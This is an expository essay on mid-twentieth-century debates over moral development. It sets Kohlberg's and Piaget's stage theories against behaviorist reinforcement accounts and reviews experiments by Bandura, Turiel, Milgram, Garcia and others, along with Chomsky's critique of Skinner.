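In *Moral Development*, Kohlberg attacked an assumption shared by behaviorists, Freud and the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, that morality is a set of rules a culture passes on to each child. They disagreed only about whether this happens through reinforcement, identification with parents or respect for the group. Kohlberg accepted that children learn their society's rules, but he placed respect for those rules at the conventional level, which some people go beyond.

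Kohlberg based his case partly on the finding that children who have been rewarded and punished for more years do not clearly cheat less. He concluded that children's moral development does not consist of internalizing rules.

Behaviorists have a partial reply to this finding. In Coufal's version of the learning rule, a child who gains and loses something on each occasion settles at an intermediate probability of sharing and stays there however long the training lasts. If honesty works the same way, cheating would level off early and remain moderate, which is roughly what the tests show. It is also hard to design a test that tempts a 5-year-old and a 15-year-old equally. But this reply uses conditioning to explain only a steady level of honesty, not the large changes in moral judgment over the same years.

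Kohlberg also pointed to the child-rearing studies, which had found no practice that reliably produces a conscience. His most original argument concerned what rewards and punishments mean to the child. Conditioning theories treat a spanking as an event with a certain intensity and timing. Kohlberg thought that its effect on a child's morality also depends on what the child takes it to show. His son, who was in second grade, told him that he did not want to be one of the "bad boys", by which he meant the ones who don't put their books back and get yelled at. The boy had drawn a conclusion about good and evil from the teacher's efforts to keep the classroom orderly. At six, the same son (or a brother of his) said that only fear of the police keeps people from stealing. Kohlberg told him that most people think stealing is wrong and would not want others to take things from them. The boy answered,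 "I just don't see it", although he could easily have repeated what his father had said, and his father's approval was presumably a strong reinforcer.

Kohlberg and two colleagues, Krebs and Brener, tested the idea with a story. A boy is told to look after his baby brother while their mother is out. He watches the baby attentively, but his mother spanks him when she comes home. The researchers asked children whether the boy was good or bad. Most four-year-olds ignored what he had done and said he was bad because he got punished. By age seven, a majority said he was good even though he got punished.

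Behaviorists can explain the four-year-olds fairly easily. In these children's experience, spankings usually follow bad behavior, so they have learned to treat a spanking as a sign of it. They may also have remembered the end of the story better than the beginning. The seven-year-olds are harder to explain, because they distinguished bad behavior from punishment even though their parents had nearly always paired the two. A behaviorist could say that by seven a child has seen enough unfair punishments, or heard adults call enough of them unfair, to tell the difference. That may be so, but the child would still need some way of recognizing that a punishment is unfair, and reinforcement theorists had not said what it is.

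The study is weak evidence on its own. Kohlberg describes it in a few sentences and does not say how many children took part. The children judged a character in a story, so the results do not show how they would react to being spanked unfairly themselves. A child who calls the boy good may still stop babysitting if it leads to spankings, as Skinner would have expected, and nothing in the study contradicts this.

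Kohlberg added that even children with permissive parents start out defining "bad" by punishment. The punishments they hear about from teachers, police and other children's parents seem to be enough to produce this thinking. Harsh discipline or a punitive culture can make it last into adolescence or adulthood, but he denied that they cause it. This fits his general view that a child's surroundings affect the speed of development more than its direction.

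### What Kohlberg rejected in Piaget

Kohlberg also used the story of the spanked boy against Piaget, who had said that young children ignore intentions because they regard rules as sacred. The boy had obeyed his mother, so a child who revered adults' rules should have called him good, but most four-year-olds did not. Kohlberg concluded that young children have a more or less practical concern with what happens to people, and little reverence for rules.

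Other researchers found that between the ages of 5 and 12, American children became more flexible about the rules of games but more rigid about moral rules and laws. Piaget had generalized from children's views of the rules of marbles to their views of moral rules, but the two apparently develop in opposite directions at this age.

Kohlberg found no general support for two more of Piaget's claims. Children did not typically move from obeying adults to being loyal to peers, or from seeing justice as conformity to seeing it as equality. Children who spent more time with peers were also no more advanced on the changes Piaget had described. Popular children were well ahead of unpopular ones on Kohlberg's own stages, but he attributed this partly to the popular children's families, who talked with them more, shared decisions with them and pointed out how their acts affected other people. He thought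 any group in which a child has to see things from other people's points of view would help, and that friends had no special role.

Kohlberg accepted three of Piaget's findings, which researchers had replicated in Western, Asian, American Indian and Malaysian groups. As children get older, they give more weight to intentions, realize that people can disagree about what is right, and stop thinking that an act is bad simply because someone will punish it. These changes matter most to the dispute with behaviorism, so Kohlberg's corrections left Piaget's case largely intact.

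### Why rewarding virtues is not enough

Kohlberg's objection to moral training was partly philosophical. Since the 1920s many American schools had tried to instill traits such as honesty, service and self-control through example and praise, which he called the "bag of virtues" approach. Everyone can agree on a list of virtues, he argued, because the words hide disagreements about their meaning. Student protesters in the 1960s considered their behavior courageous and idealistic, while their opponents considered it irresponsible. A teacher who praises "cooperation" may only be praising obedience, which teaches children what she likes but gives them no way to judge whether she is right.

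Kohlberg also thought that virtues such as honesty have exceptions. Honesty forbids stealing, but most people at his higher stages would allow Heinz to steal the drug that might save his wife's life. He believed that justice, which he took to mean giving everyone's claims equal weight, has no exceptions and can settle conflicts between the other rules. One cannot train justice as a habit, because a just act may be a theft on one occasion and the return of stolen goods on another.

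Skinner would have answered that teachers who lead discussions of the Heinz dilemma also smile at some answers and frown at others. Kohlberg eventually conceded something to the behaviorists. Snarey and Samuelson quote a 1978 statement in which he said that an educator must also be "a socializer, teaching value content and behavior". He had once rejected this as indoctrination, but now accepted it as long as students share in making the rules and can challenge the teacher. His work in schools had persuaded him that a teacher has to deal with stealing in the classroom as well as with students' reasoning about it.

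### Moral level and conduct

Hartshorne and May had found that knowing the approved answers did little to make children honest, but Kohlberg expected that how maturely they reasoned would affect their conduct more. In *Moral Development* he reported that 11 percent of college students at the principled level cheated in an experiment, compared with about half of those at the conventional level.

In 1971 Kohlberg added a study of 100 sixth graders. About 75 percent of those below the principled level cheated, compared with 20 percent of those at stages 5 and 6. The result is doubtful because sixth graders are about 12 years old, and under the stricter scoring Kohlberg later adopted, stage 5 does not appear until the mid-twenties. So principled reasoning as he came to define it probably does not explain why some children were honest. Intelligence may, since it is correlated with both honesty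 and moral judgment.

Kohlberg's most dramatic figures concern the obedience experiments of Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes how an experimenter ordered volunteers to punish a learner's mistakes with increasingly severe electric shocks. The generator's 30 switches had labels running from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner was working with the experimenter. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 went on to the highest shock. Kohlberg reported that 75 percent of morally principled subjects refused to go on, compared with 13 percent of the rest.

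Kohlberg's interview seemed to identify the people who refused to continue. If it did, this is important evidence against explaining moral conduct by reinforcement. Nobody in the laboratory rewarded people for refusing, the experimenter wanted them to continue, and everyone was under the same pressure. A behaviorist would have to say that those who refused had a different history of reinforcement, and would have no way of identifying them in advance.

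However, the figures are doubtful for several reasons. Kohlberg gives no sample size in either article. In the encyclopedia article, he appears to rely on his unpublished 1966 manuscript, and the 75 percent refers to principled subjects, which would include stage 5. In the 1971 article, it refers to stage 6 alone, and he explains that stage 5 reasoning does not clearly require people to refuse, since the volunteer and the learner had both agreed to take part. The same percentages are unlikely to be right for both groupings.

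The 1971 article also cites Milgram's 1963 paper as the source and calls the subjects undergraduates. According to Macmillan, Milgram's subjects were men aged 20 to 50. Kohlberg's figures therefore probably come from a different group. Some arithmetic points the same way. Suppose that a fraction *x* of the subjects were at stage 6. The share who refused would then be

0.75*x* + 0.13(1 − *x*).

In Milgram's paper, 14 of 40 subjects (35 percent) refused. To produce that rate, about a third of the subjects would have to have been at stage 6, which Kohlberg later had trouble finding at all. If one in twenty had been at stage 6, only about 16 percent would have refused. The figures may still reflect a real difference, but the 75 percent refusal rate at stage 6 could easily describe a handful of people.

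A study by Norma Haan, Brewster Smith and Jeanne Block is better documented. They gave moral interviews to more than 200 students at Berkeley, where students had to decide in 1964 whether to join a sit-in for political free speech. About 80 percent of those at stage 6 sat in, and about half of those at stage 5, but only 10 percent of those at stages 3 and 4. About 60 percent of those at stage 2 also sat in. Kohlberg explained that these students had rejected conventional morality without finding anything to replace it, and he took the result to show that an act is moral only if the reasons behind it are. This is consistent with his theory, but it also means that a student's decision to sit in was a poor guide to whether the student was at the most or the least mature end of the scale.

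Researchers did not find the same pattern in some later protests, apparently because those protests were not about moral principles. Crain reports that Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and concluded that moral reasoning and conduct are related overall. Blasi thought other things must also matter, such as how strongly people feel they should live up to their own judgments.

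## Whether praise and example can change moral judgment

Kohlberg's interviews traced how reasoning changes as children grow up, but they could not show what causes the change. In the 1960s psychologists on both sides tried to produce such changes. Piaget and Kohlberg expected moral judgment to change slowly and in one direction. If in one afternoon an adult could get one child to judge by intentions instead of damage, and another child to do the reverse, Piaget's two kinds of morality would look like habits.

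### Learning without reward

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, ran the best-known of these experiments. He developed social learning theory, the view that children learn much of their conduct by watching other people, whom psychologists call models. He had trained at the University of Iowa, a center of Hull's learning theory. He continued to use the term "reinforcement" but came to think that people can learn without being reinforced.

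Bandura first disagreed with Miller and Dollard. In their example, a small boy learns to copy his older brother because he happens to run after him and gets candy. On this account, a child has to perform an act before he can learn it. This may explain why the boy keeps copying things he can already do, such as running, but not how he learns something new. According to EBSCO, Bandura had a similar objection to Skinner's operant conditioning, which works on acts that have already occurred and so has trouble explaining an act that someone gets right the first time.

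In 1965 Bandura published an experiment that separated what children learn from what they do. He showed 66 nursery school children a film in which an adult attacked an inflatable clown, the Bobo doll, in unusual ways. The film had three endings. In one, as Texas Wesleyan University describes it, a second adult called the attacker a "strong champion" and gave him candy and soft drinks. In another, the second adult called him a "big bully" and spanked him with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, nothing happened to him.

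The experimenter then left each child alone with a Bobo doll and gave no instructions. Macmillan reports that children who had seen the attacker punished copied him much less than the others did. Children who had seen him rewarded copied him about as much as those who had seen no consequences. Next the experimenter offered snacks and stickers for every act the child could reproduce. Nearly all the children could now show what the adult had done, regardless of which ending they had seen.

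The children had learned the acts while watching the film, before anyone offered them a reward. UTEP's *Albert Bandura* states that reinforcement gives people a reason to show what they have learned but does not help them learn it. A boy who sees a bully punished may therefore hold back but still know how to bully. Whether he does it later depends on what he expects to happen, which fits Hartshorne and May's finding that children cheated more when they were unlikely to be caught.

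Followers of Skinner replied with the idea of "generalized imitation". Adults reward children for copying many different acts, and in experiments children who had earned such rewards went on copying acts that nobody rewarded. On this view "doing what the adult did" is a single operant that covers many acts, much as "sharing" covers both handing over a toy and splitting a biscuit. Bandura's children had been imitating people for years before they saw the film, so his experiment cannot show that imitation needs no history of reward. But Texas Wesleyan University points out that a general habit of copying does not explain why children copy some people and not others, or how they copy an act long after seeing it. To copy an act later, the child must have kept some record of it, which the behaviorist reply leaves out.

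### Models against praise

The Bobo doll experiment concerned conduct, but two years earlier Bandura and Frederick McDonald had used a similar idea to test moral judgment. *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments* (Utech, 1971) describes their study in detail. Bandura and McDonald used pairs of stories like Piaget's about the broken cups. With a 12-item test, they picked out 36 children who mostly judged by damage and 48 who mostly judged by intentions.

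Children in one group took turns with a woman who answered similar stories aloud. She always used the standard the child did not use. The experimenter praised her for it and praised the child for any answer that agreed with hers. In another group, he praised only the woman. The last group had no model, and the experimenter praised the child for answers that went against his or her usual standard. Right afterward, a different experimenter took the child to another room and, with no model present, asked about new stories.

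Children who had heard the model moved significantly toward her standard and kept to it in the other room. Praising them as well made no difference. Children who got praise without a model did not change significantly. The model was about as effective at moving children from judging by intentions back to judging by damage as in the opposite direction, which Piaget's theory did not predict.

Bandura and McDonald's result counts against direct reinforcement as well as against Piaget, but how strongly depends on the speed of learning. Before the training, children gave about 20 percent of their answers in the direction the experimenters wanted. Under Bush and Mosteller's rule, suppose a child starts at *p* = 0.20 and *p* changes only after praise. With *c* at 0.2, the child earns the first praise after five stories on average and the fourth after about eleven or twelve, which raises *p* to 0.67.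 With *c* at 0.05, the child earns only two praises in the same time, and *p* reaches about 0.28. If a child answers only a dozen stories, then, the experiment can rule out fast learning from praise but not slow learning, which could still add up over years of praise from parents.

Crowley (1968) got better results from reward, apparently because he gave children more chances to earn it. He worked with children who judged by damage and wrote pairs of stories in which the damage was equal, so they could answer only by judging intentions or by guessing, which would be right half the time. Each child had 15 stories in each of three sessions and received a poker chip, exchangeable for prizes, for every correct answer. The trained children did better than an untrained group when tested 18 or 19 days later. Explaining the right answers as well as giving chips did not measurably improve the results.

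### Copying an answer or understanding it

In *Social Learning and Piaget's Theory of Moral Development* (1969), Philip Cowan, Jonas Langer and two colleagues objected to Bandura and McDonald's argument against Piaget. They said that Piaget had not set a fixed age of about seven for the change in moral judgment, and that he thought social experience was essential to it, so showing that other people influence a child did not refute him. Many of the children also seemed to be changing already, since a fifth of their answers fitted the other standard. Bandura and McDonald had tested the children immediately after the training, and had counted only which child in the story they judged naughtier, ignoring their reasons.

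These are good objections, and Cowan and his colleagues repeated the experiment to address them. They included children who were firmly committed to one standard, tested some children two weeks later, and scored the children's reasons as well as their choices. They got nearly the same results. Bandura replied that the model had changed children's judgments regardless of the direction of the training, the delay before testing, or whether the experimenters scored choices or reasons.

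The question about reasons matters because in Piaget's stories the child who means well always does more damage. A child can therefore give every "mature" answer by picking whoever broke less, without thinking about intentions. A child who wants to agree with the woman could work out this rule after two or three stories. Scoring the reasons makes it less likely that children are only following the rule, although they can also copy a sentence such as "he was trying to steal." Crowley made the damage equal in his stories, so the rule could not work. Even so, he did not think the children had acquired a new idea, partly because they rarely mentioned intentions unless he asked.

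Crowley drew on an experiment by Jan Smedslund, a Norwegian psychologist. Young children often think that a ball of clay changes weight when someone rolls it into a sausage. Smedslund taught some of them that the weight stays the same, then showed them evidence that seemed to contradict this. Children he had taught gave up the idea more easily than children who had reached it without training. Bandura and McDonald did not try anything like this with moral judgments. Challenging children's judgments in this way would be a better test than retesting them after two weeks, because a child who understands why intentions matter should be able to argue with an adult who denies that they do.

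Bandura and McDonald's model named the naughtier child, gave a reason and received praise. Dworkin (1968) tried to separate the effects of these in an experiment with girls, using a control group that heard the stories without a model. Girls who heard reasons changed the most, and the difference lasted three weeks. Utech chose 100 children between six and ten from two Lutheran schools in Chicago, half of whom clearly judged by damage and half by intentions. A woman answered stories by the standard opposite to each child's, with or without approval from the experimenter, and with or without an explanation. Utech tested everyone again three weeks later.

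The example alone had a strong effect in Utech's experiment, and approval never increased it. That agrees with Bandura's film experiment, in which rewarding the attacker did not make children copy him more. But children who judged by damage changed more than children who judged by intentions. Explanations helped the children who judged by damage accept the woman's standard, but did not help those who judged by intentions. Utech took the effect of example as support for Bandura, and the fact that explanations helped only one group as support for Piaget.

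The evidence seems to show that an adult's example can move a child toward judging by intentions or toward judging by damage. Reasons seem to be more persuasive when they point out something the child has overlooked. For example, "he didn't mean to" gives a child who has only been counting broken cups something new to consider. A child who already considers both damage and intentions probably learns little from hearing that 15 cups is a lot.

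In 1969, Guy LeFurgy and Gerald Woloshin found a similar difference over a longer period among 53 students aged 13 and 14. They used dilemmas in which a rule conflicts with someone's special circumstances, such as whether a man may keep money he has found to pay for his wife's operation. Over headphones, each student heard what seemed to be the opinions of five others. These were recordings, and all opposed the student's usual view. Students who normally favored the rule and students who normally favored the exception both moved sharply toward the group's view.

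LeFurgy and Woloshin retested the students an average of about 100 days later. Students they had moved toward the more mature view, which makes allowance for circumstances, had kept more of the change, while those they had moved toward strict rules had gradually drifted back. Kohlberg's followers could say that people do not permanently give up a way of thinking they understand to be better. A behaviorist could say that parents and friends kept rewarding the mature answers, but not the strict ones, after the experiment. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations because nobody recorded what the students heard at home during those 100 days.

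### Arguments one stage above

Elliot Turiel, who worked with Kohlberg, designed a test that gave children no answer to copy. In *An Experimental Test of the Sequentiality of Developmental Stages in the Child's Moral Judgments* (1966), he interviewed seventh-grade boys to find each one's main stage of reasoning. In another session he discussed new dilemmas with them and offered arguments for and against each action. The arguments each boy heard all came from a single stage, which was one below his own, one above it, or two above it. Boys in a control group heard no arguments. A week later Turiel interviewed all the boys again.

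The boys took up reasoning from one stage above their own more readily than reasoning from two stages above or one below. Almost any theory would predict the failure of arguments two stages above, which may have been too hard. The failure of arguments one stage below is more informative, because the boys could certainly understand them and, on Kohlberg's theory, had used them when they were younger. If children picked up whatever adults said to them, these arguments should have been the easiest to adopt.

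A behaviorist can reply that adults have spent years correcting the boys when they gave childish reasons, so the boys now associate stage 2 arguments with disapproval. Later researchers found that people generally prefer arguments from stages above their own and reject those below. The same reply could explain this finding, but it would need some evidence, since many parents do not reason at the highest stages.

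The effects were modest, and Turiel talked to each boy only briefly. The experiment also depended on the first interview placing each boy at the right stage. If, for example, scorers had placed 60 percent of boys correctly, 20 percent one stage too low and 20 percent one stage too high, then a fifth of the boys meant to hear arguments one stage above their own would have heard arguments at their own stage, and another fifth would have heard arguments two stages above it. Such errors would blur a real difference between the groups more often than create a false one, but they make a small difference hard to interpret.

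### Could anyone measure the stages?

In 1974, William Kurtines and Esther Greif argued in *Psychological Bulletin* that Kohlberg's evidence could not support his theory because his measure was unreliable, meaning that it might not give the same person the same score twice. Researchers did not all use the same dilemmas or ask the same questions, and scoring required a great deal of judgment. Kohlberg had not published the usual statistics on whether scores agree from one occasion to the next or from one set of dilemmas to another. Kurtines and Greif also found little evidence that the stages predict conduct or always come in the same order.

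The attack threatened much of the case against behaviorism. If the scores were mostly noise, then Turiel could not reliably choose arguments one stage above a boy's own, and the regular sequence of stages might be mainly a product of the scoring. But the attack did not show that reinforcement explains moral judgment, since Bandura's studies used Piaget's stories and measured a simpler choice.

Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman answered in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), which reported the 20-year follow-up of Kohlberg's original boys. They used the stricter manual, with fixed sets of dilemmas. Correlations between scorers, and between two interviews of the same person a few weeks apart, were above 0.9. The few backward shifts over several years were less frequent than those between interviews a few weeks apart, so ordinary measurement error could account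 for them.

This is a strong answer to the complaint about reliability. The correlations are somewhat higher than they would be in a classroom, because the people tested ranged widely in age, and it is easier to rank a 10-year-old and a 30-year-old consistently than two 10-year-olds. Reliable scoring does not prove that the categories are right. Scorers could agree perfectly about a feature of people's speech, such as how abstract it is, that has less to do with morality than Kohlberg supposed.

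Turiel came to think that better scoring was not enough. *Social Domain Theory* describes how Kohlberg's group responded to irregularities in the long-term data by adjusting the stage descriptions, while others changed the theory. Turiel and his colleagues changed it by distinguishing children's ideas about morality from their other ideas about social life.

The order of the stages is also less clear on the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to rate prepared statements instead of producing their own reasons, so a scorer does not have to interpret anything. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, gave it to 234 people in three age groups, including adults who were more representative than those in an earlier study from 1978. They could not reproduce the earlier result and found no clear evidence of an order among the stages. This may be partly because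 recognizing a good argument is easier than inventing one. But if the order appears only when people produce their own reasons, it may partly reflect what they can put into words.

### The stages in behaviorist terms

By the 1990s some behaviorists accepted that moral reasoning changes in a roughly regular way and tried to explain this themselves. They called their field behavior analysis, the study of behavior in Skinner's tradition. In 1991 Kurtines and Jacob Gewirtz edited a handbook of moral development. In their chapter for it, Gewirtz and Martha Peláez set aside stages and moral principles and asked how children acquire moral acts.

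On Gewirtz and Peláez's account, consequences shape a young child's conduct directly until the child learns to talk. After that, rules control much of it, including rules that children make up for themselves. This explains how someone can act morally and suffer for it. A girl who sits at lunch with a boy her classmates torment loses her friends' company, but she may be following a rule, "stick up for people", that has served her well elsewhere. Gewirtz and Peláez also treated moral reasoning as behavior with its own causes and consequences. Their account includes one fixed sequence, since children must learn language before they can follow spoken rules. Otherwise, they tried to explain how children acquire what Piaget and Kohlberg had described, and did not try to derive the stages.

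In *Moral Behavior and the Development of Verbal Regulation* (1998), Hayes, Gifford and Hayes distinguished three ways of following a rule. A girl who is told "share your crayons" might follow it in any of these ways. In *pliance*, she shares because people have rewarded her for doing as she is told. In *tracking*, she shares because she has found that the rule describes the world correctly, for example that children who share get to borrow things. In *augmenting*, the rule changes how rewarding something is to her. If she hears that "friends share", sharing may become satisfying in itself because she likes being a friend.

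Hayes, Gifford and Hayes added three further steps, in which people become concerned about how others follow rules. The six steps resemble Kohlberg's six stages:

| Step | What matters to the person | Similar stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pliance | Other people's reaction to obedience | 1 |
| Tracking | What actually follows from the act | 2 |
| Augmenting | Being a certain kind of person, such as a good friend | 3 |
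| Social concern for pliance | That everyone obeys the rules | 4 |
| Social concern for tracking | That the group's rules have good results | 5 |
| Social concern for augmenting | Which values the group adopts | 6 |

The scheme partly explains the order of its stages. Social concern for tracking has to come after tracking, because a person can hardly care whether others follow rules that work without first knowing what it is for a rule to work. It is less obvious why pliance should precede tracking. A toddler who hears "hot", touches the stove and believes the word next time is already tracking, perhaps before she obeys many commands just to please people. Hayes, Gifford and Hayes made the modest claim that the order is a rough progression. To explain why children everywhere ask "will I be punished?" before "what do I get?", they would have to show that no ordinary schedule of rewards could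 reverse that order.

Other behaviorists conceded the difficulty. In *A Quantitative Behavior-Analytic Theory of Development*, Commons and Miller (1998) wrote that accounts such as Bijou and Baer's had explained why behavior changes but not why it changes in a fixed order. If adults can shape any behavior with the right rewards, the order should be arbitrary and easy to alter. They thought this was one reason developmental psychologists had lost interest in behaviorism.

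Commons and Miller proposed that the order of development comes from the tasks. One task is more complex than another if it is defined in terms of the simpler one and organizes it in a way that is not arbitrary. A child who can add and multiply may still not be able to work out that 5 × (1 + 3) equals (5 × 1) + (5 × 3), because this requires coordinating the two operations. Rewards cannot teach a child to coordinate operations the child has not yet learned. The same reasoning applies to morality. To be a loyal friend, a child has to see that an exchange of favors can be unequal today and still be fair over a year, which requires some idea of an exchange.

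They tested the proposal by giving adults and fifth and sixth graders problems about a balance beam and about laundry, arranged in an order of complexity worked out in advance. That order accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in the problems' difficulty. People who solved only the simpler problems rarely or never solved the more complex ones. This is good evidence about those problems, but it does not trace anyone's development, because each person took the test once, and it included no moral problems. Some of their colleagues had applied the method to Kohlberg's interviews.

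Of these accounts, only Commons and Miller's explains in general why some abilities must come before others, and that explanation does not rest on reinforcement. They held that the sequence stays the same even when rewards favor learning things out of order. In their account, rewards and experience affect how quickly a child moves along the sequence and where the child stops. Kohlberg had said something similar about a child's surroundings.

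## Objections from animal learning and language, 1959 to 1974

Conditioning also lost support outside moral psychology. Between 1959 and 1974, animal trainers, a linguist and researchers on human learning challenged assumptions that Mowrer, Eysenck and Skinner had shared. All three had applied principles from laboratory experiments, many of them on animals, to the upbringing of children. If those principles failed with some animals, or had no clear meaning outside the laboratory, they could hardly explain how children develop a conscience.

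### Animals that drifted back to instinct

Learning theorists generally assumed that it made little difference which act they trained or which signal they used. According to a psychology textbook by Myers, Gregory Kimble claimed in 1956 that an experimenter can condition nearly anything an animal does to anything the animal can perceive.

Keller and Marian Breland had studied with Skinner and ran a company that trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a series of failures that nothing in behaviorism had prepared them for. They rewarded a raccoon with food for picking up a coin and dropping it into a metal box. The raccoon had some trouble letting go of one coin. When they required two coins, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them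 together and dipping them into the box, and the rubbing got worse even though it never brought food.

Breland and Breland trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" for food. The pigs learned quickly, but after weeks or months, one after another began to drop the coin on the way, push it along with its snout and toss it in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and no longer earned enough to eat. Breland and Breland called this "instinctive drift", because the learned behavior gave way to what the species does to get food in the wild. Pigs root in the ground, and raccoons, which rubbed their coins together, may use the same movement to remove the shell of a crayfish.

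According to reinforcement theory, the rooting and rubbing should have died out, since they only delayed the food. A hungrier pig should also have worked faster, but hunger made the problem worse. A behaviorist could partly explain this by classical conditioning: the coins regularly came before food, so the animals may have come to treat them like food. This seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why a raccoon rubs and a pig roots, which a trainer can't explain without knowing what each species does with its food.

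Breland and Breland had made a living from conditioning techniques and still accepted them, but they rejected the assumptions that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species are unimportant, and that all responses are about equally easy to condition to all stimuli. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalls that some behavior analysts thought the couple had abandoned them. Skinner thought so too at first, though he and the couple later made up. His comparison of reinforcement with natural selection allowed for inherited behavior, but he had said little about how such behavior might limit what a trainer can teach.

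The Brelands did not train children, so their findings bear on morality only indirectly. If children inherit tendencies to comfort someone who cries or to hit back when hit, praise may easily strengthen the habit of comforting but have more trouble teaching them not to hit back. The Brelands' pigs also performed well for weeks before they got worse, so a short experiment can miss a later decline. Aronfreed and Reber tested their schoolboys soon after the training and could have missed one.

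### What rats blame for illness

John Garcia and Robert Koelling published a more controlled challenge in 1966. Thirsty rats drank sweet water from a tube, and each lick set off a flash and a click. Afterward some rats received electric shocks, while X-rays or a toxic drug made others ill. The experimenters then tested the rats with sweet water and with "bright, noisy" water separately.

As Garcia (1981) reports, the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but not the bright, noisy water, and the rats that had received shocks did the reverse. Several journals rejected the paper. One reviewer objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a reinforcer, and Garcia remarked that this reviewer apparently thought people did know how shock worked. When he and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, rats learned to avoid pellets of a particular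 size after shock and pellets of a particular taste after illness.

The design is strong because each cue worked with one punishment and failed with the other. The rats could evidently notice the light and the click, because they learned to avoid them after shocks. Illness was evidently unpleasant enough, because it made them avoid the sweet water. Kimble's rule could not explain why they failed to connect the light and the click with illness.

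*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the experiment lacked important controls, which later researchers supplied. For example, the experiment did not rule out that illness makes a rat wary of any taste, even one that had not come before the illness. Gemberling and Domjan reported in 1982 that one-day-old rats already connected tastes with illness and textures with shock, so the difference probably does not depend on much experience of eating.

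Garcia's work also complicated the rules about timing. Rats can learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes hours later, a delay that has not worked for other kinds of learning. In the experiments of Solomon and Aronfreed, a few seconds made a large difference to how well punishment worked. A rule about delay in one kind of learning may not hold for another, so psychologists have to study the timing of moral discipline in children directly.

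Selective learning may also partly explain why Bregman could not reproduce Watson's result. Watson used a live rat with Albert, while Bregman used wooden and cloth objects. Infants may learn to fear animals more readily than blocks, although Bregman's noise may just have been too mild. Neither experiment shows whether children are equally selective about which acts they learn to feel guilty about.

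### Chomsky's charge

The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a more general objection in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). Skinner's book, published in 1957, tried to explain speech by present stimuli and past reinforcement. Chomsky accepted that terms such as "stimulus" and "reinforcement" are fairly clear when a rat presses a bar for food. He argued that outside the laboratory, they apply to almost nothing people say unless their technical meanings are stretched, and that Skinner's explanations are then no more scientific than ordinary talk about what people want and believe.

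Chomsky first criticized Skinner's account of stimuli. Skinner held that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only say that some other property had controlled each remark. An observer would then be able to identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, and so could not use the stimulus to predict what the person would say.

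Chomsky thought "reinforcement" raised more serious problems. Skinner identified reinforcers by their effects, so they strengthen acts by definition. Chomsky did not object to this in the laboratory, where an experimenter can still study how to schedule them. But in *Verbal Behavior* Skinner wrote that a child alone in a nursery reinforces himself by making sounds he has heard, and that readers centuries later may reinforce a writer. In such cases the reinforcer may come after the person's death or exist only in the imagination. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a cover term for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and similar phrases.

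The same objection applies to explaining moral conduct by reinforcement. Suppose a boy finds a wallet and returns it. A Skinnerian can say that his parents have praised him for honesty. If he keeps it, the Skinnerian can say that money has been a stronger reinforcer for him than praise. Nobody recorded the boy's rewards, so the Skinnerian has inferred them from the act they are supposed to explain.

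Chomsky also argued that much learning takes place without reward. Once food was placed in a maze, rats that had already explored it without food made far fewer errors than other rats, and monkeys solved mechanical puzzles that experimenters had left in their cages. Children of immigrants pick up a language from other children in the street, often better than parents who work hard at it. People constantly understand sentences they have never heard, and calling this "generalization" does not explain it. Chomsky proposed that children work out a grammar for themselves, using some inborn capacity.

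Kohlberg's view of moral development is similar to Chomsky's view of language. A child who decides that an unfamiliar punishment is unfair has gone beyond the cases adults have taught, much as children do when they form new sentences. But the evidence for inborn grammar does not show that morality is inborn, and Kohlberg gave more weight than Chomsky did to experience with other people.

### MacCorquodale's reply

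Skinner never answered Chomsky's review. In a lecture reprinted with the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, he admitted, "No doubt I was shirking a responsibility". He was glad that Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, had answered it for him. In *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, MacCorquodale (1970) argued that Skinner had offered a hypothesis, that the laws found in the laboratory also govern speech, and that the lack of thorough testing did not make it false. He also thought that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of behaviorist doctrines, some of which Skinner did not hold.

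MacCorquodale was right about this last point. Chomsky used much of his evidence on learning without reward against the theory that a reward must reduce a bodily need such as hunger, though he acknowledged that Skinner rejected that theory. Skinner held that a chance to look out of a window could reinforce a monkey's behavior, just as a banana could. But he still had to explain how rats could learn a maze before anyone rewarded them with food.

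MacCorquodale could also answer part of the argument about the painting. What someone says in front of it depends on many things besides the canvas, including who is listening and what the listener has just asked. Similarly, a physicist cannot predict exactly where a leaf will land, even though the leaf obeys gravity. But physicists have measured gravity and air resistance separately and know how to combine them, while Skinner had no comparable way to measure the influences on a remark.

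Behaviorists have a good answer to the charge that the law of reinforcement is empty. Paul Meehl, MacCorquodale's colleague, argued in 1950 that an event that strengthens one act should also strengthen others, and that experimenters can check this. In 1959 David Premack showed how to predict what will act as a reinforcer. He let first graders choose between eating candy and playing pinball. Children who preferred candy then played more pinball to get it, and those who preferred pinball ate more candy for a chance to play.

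With a test like Premack's, a researcher could find out which rewards work for the boy with the wallet, use them to reward honesty, and predict that he will return the next wallet. If he kept it, the prediction would be wrong. So Chomsky was mistaken if he thought that explanations by reinforcement must be empty outside the laboratory. He was right that most such explanations of ordinary conduct, including many in *Verbal Behavior*, lacked independent evidence about the person's history. MacCorquodale defended Skinner's claims as hypotheses, but Skinner had written that the basic processes of verbal behavior were already "fairly well understood". To answer Chomsky's point about new sentences, Skinner also needed a theory of how people generalize, which he had not supplied.

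### Brewer and awareness

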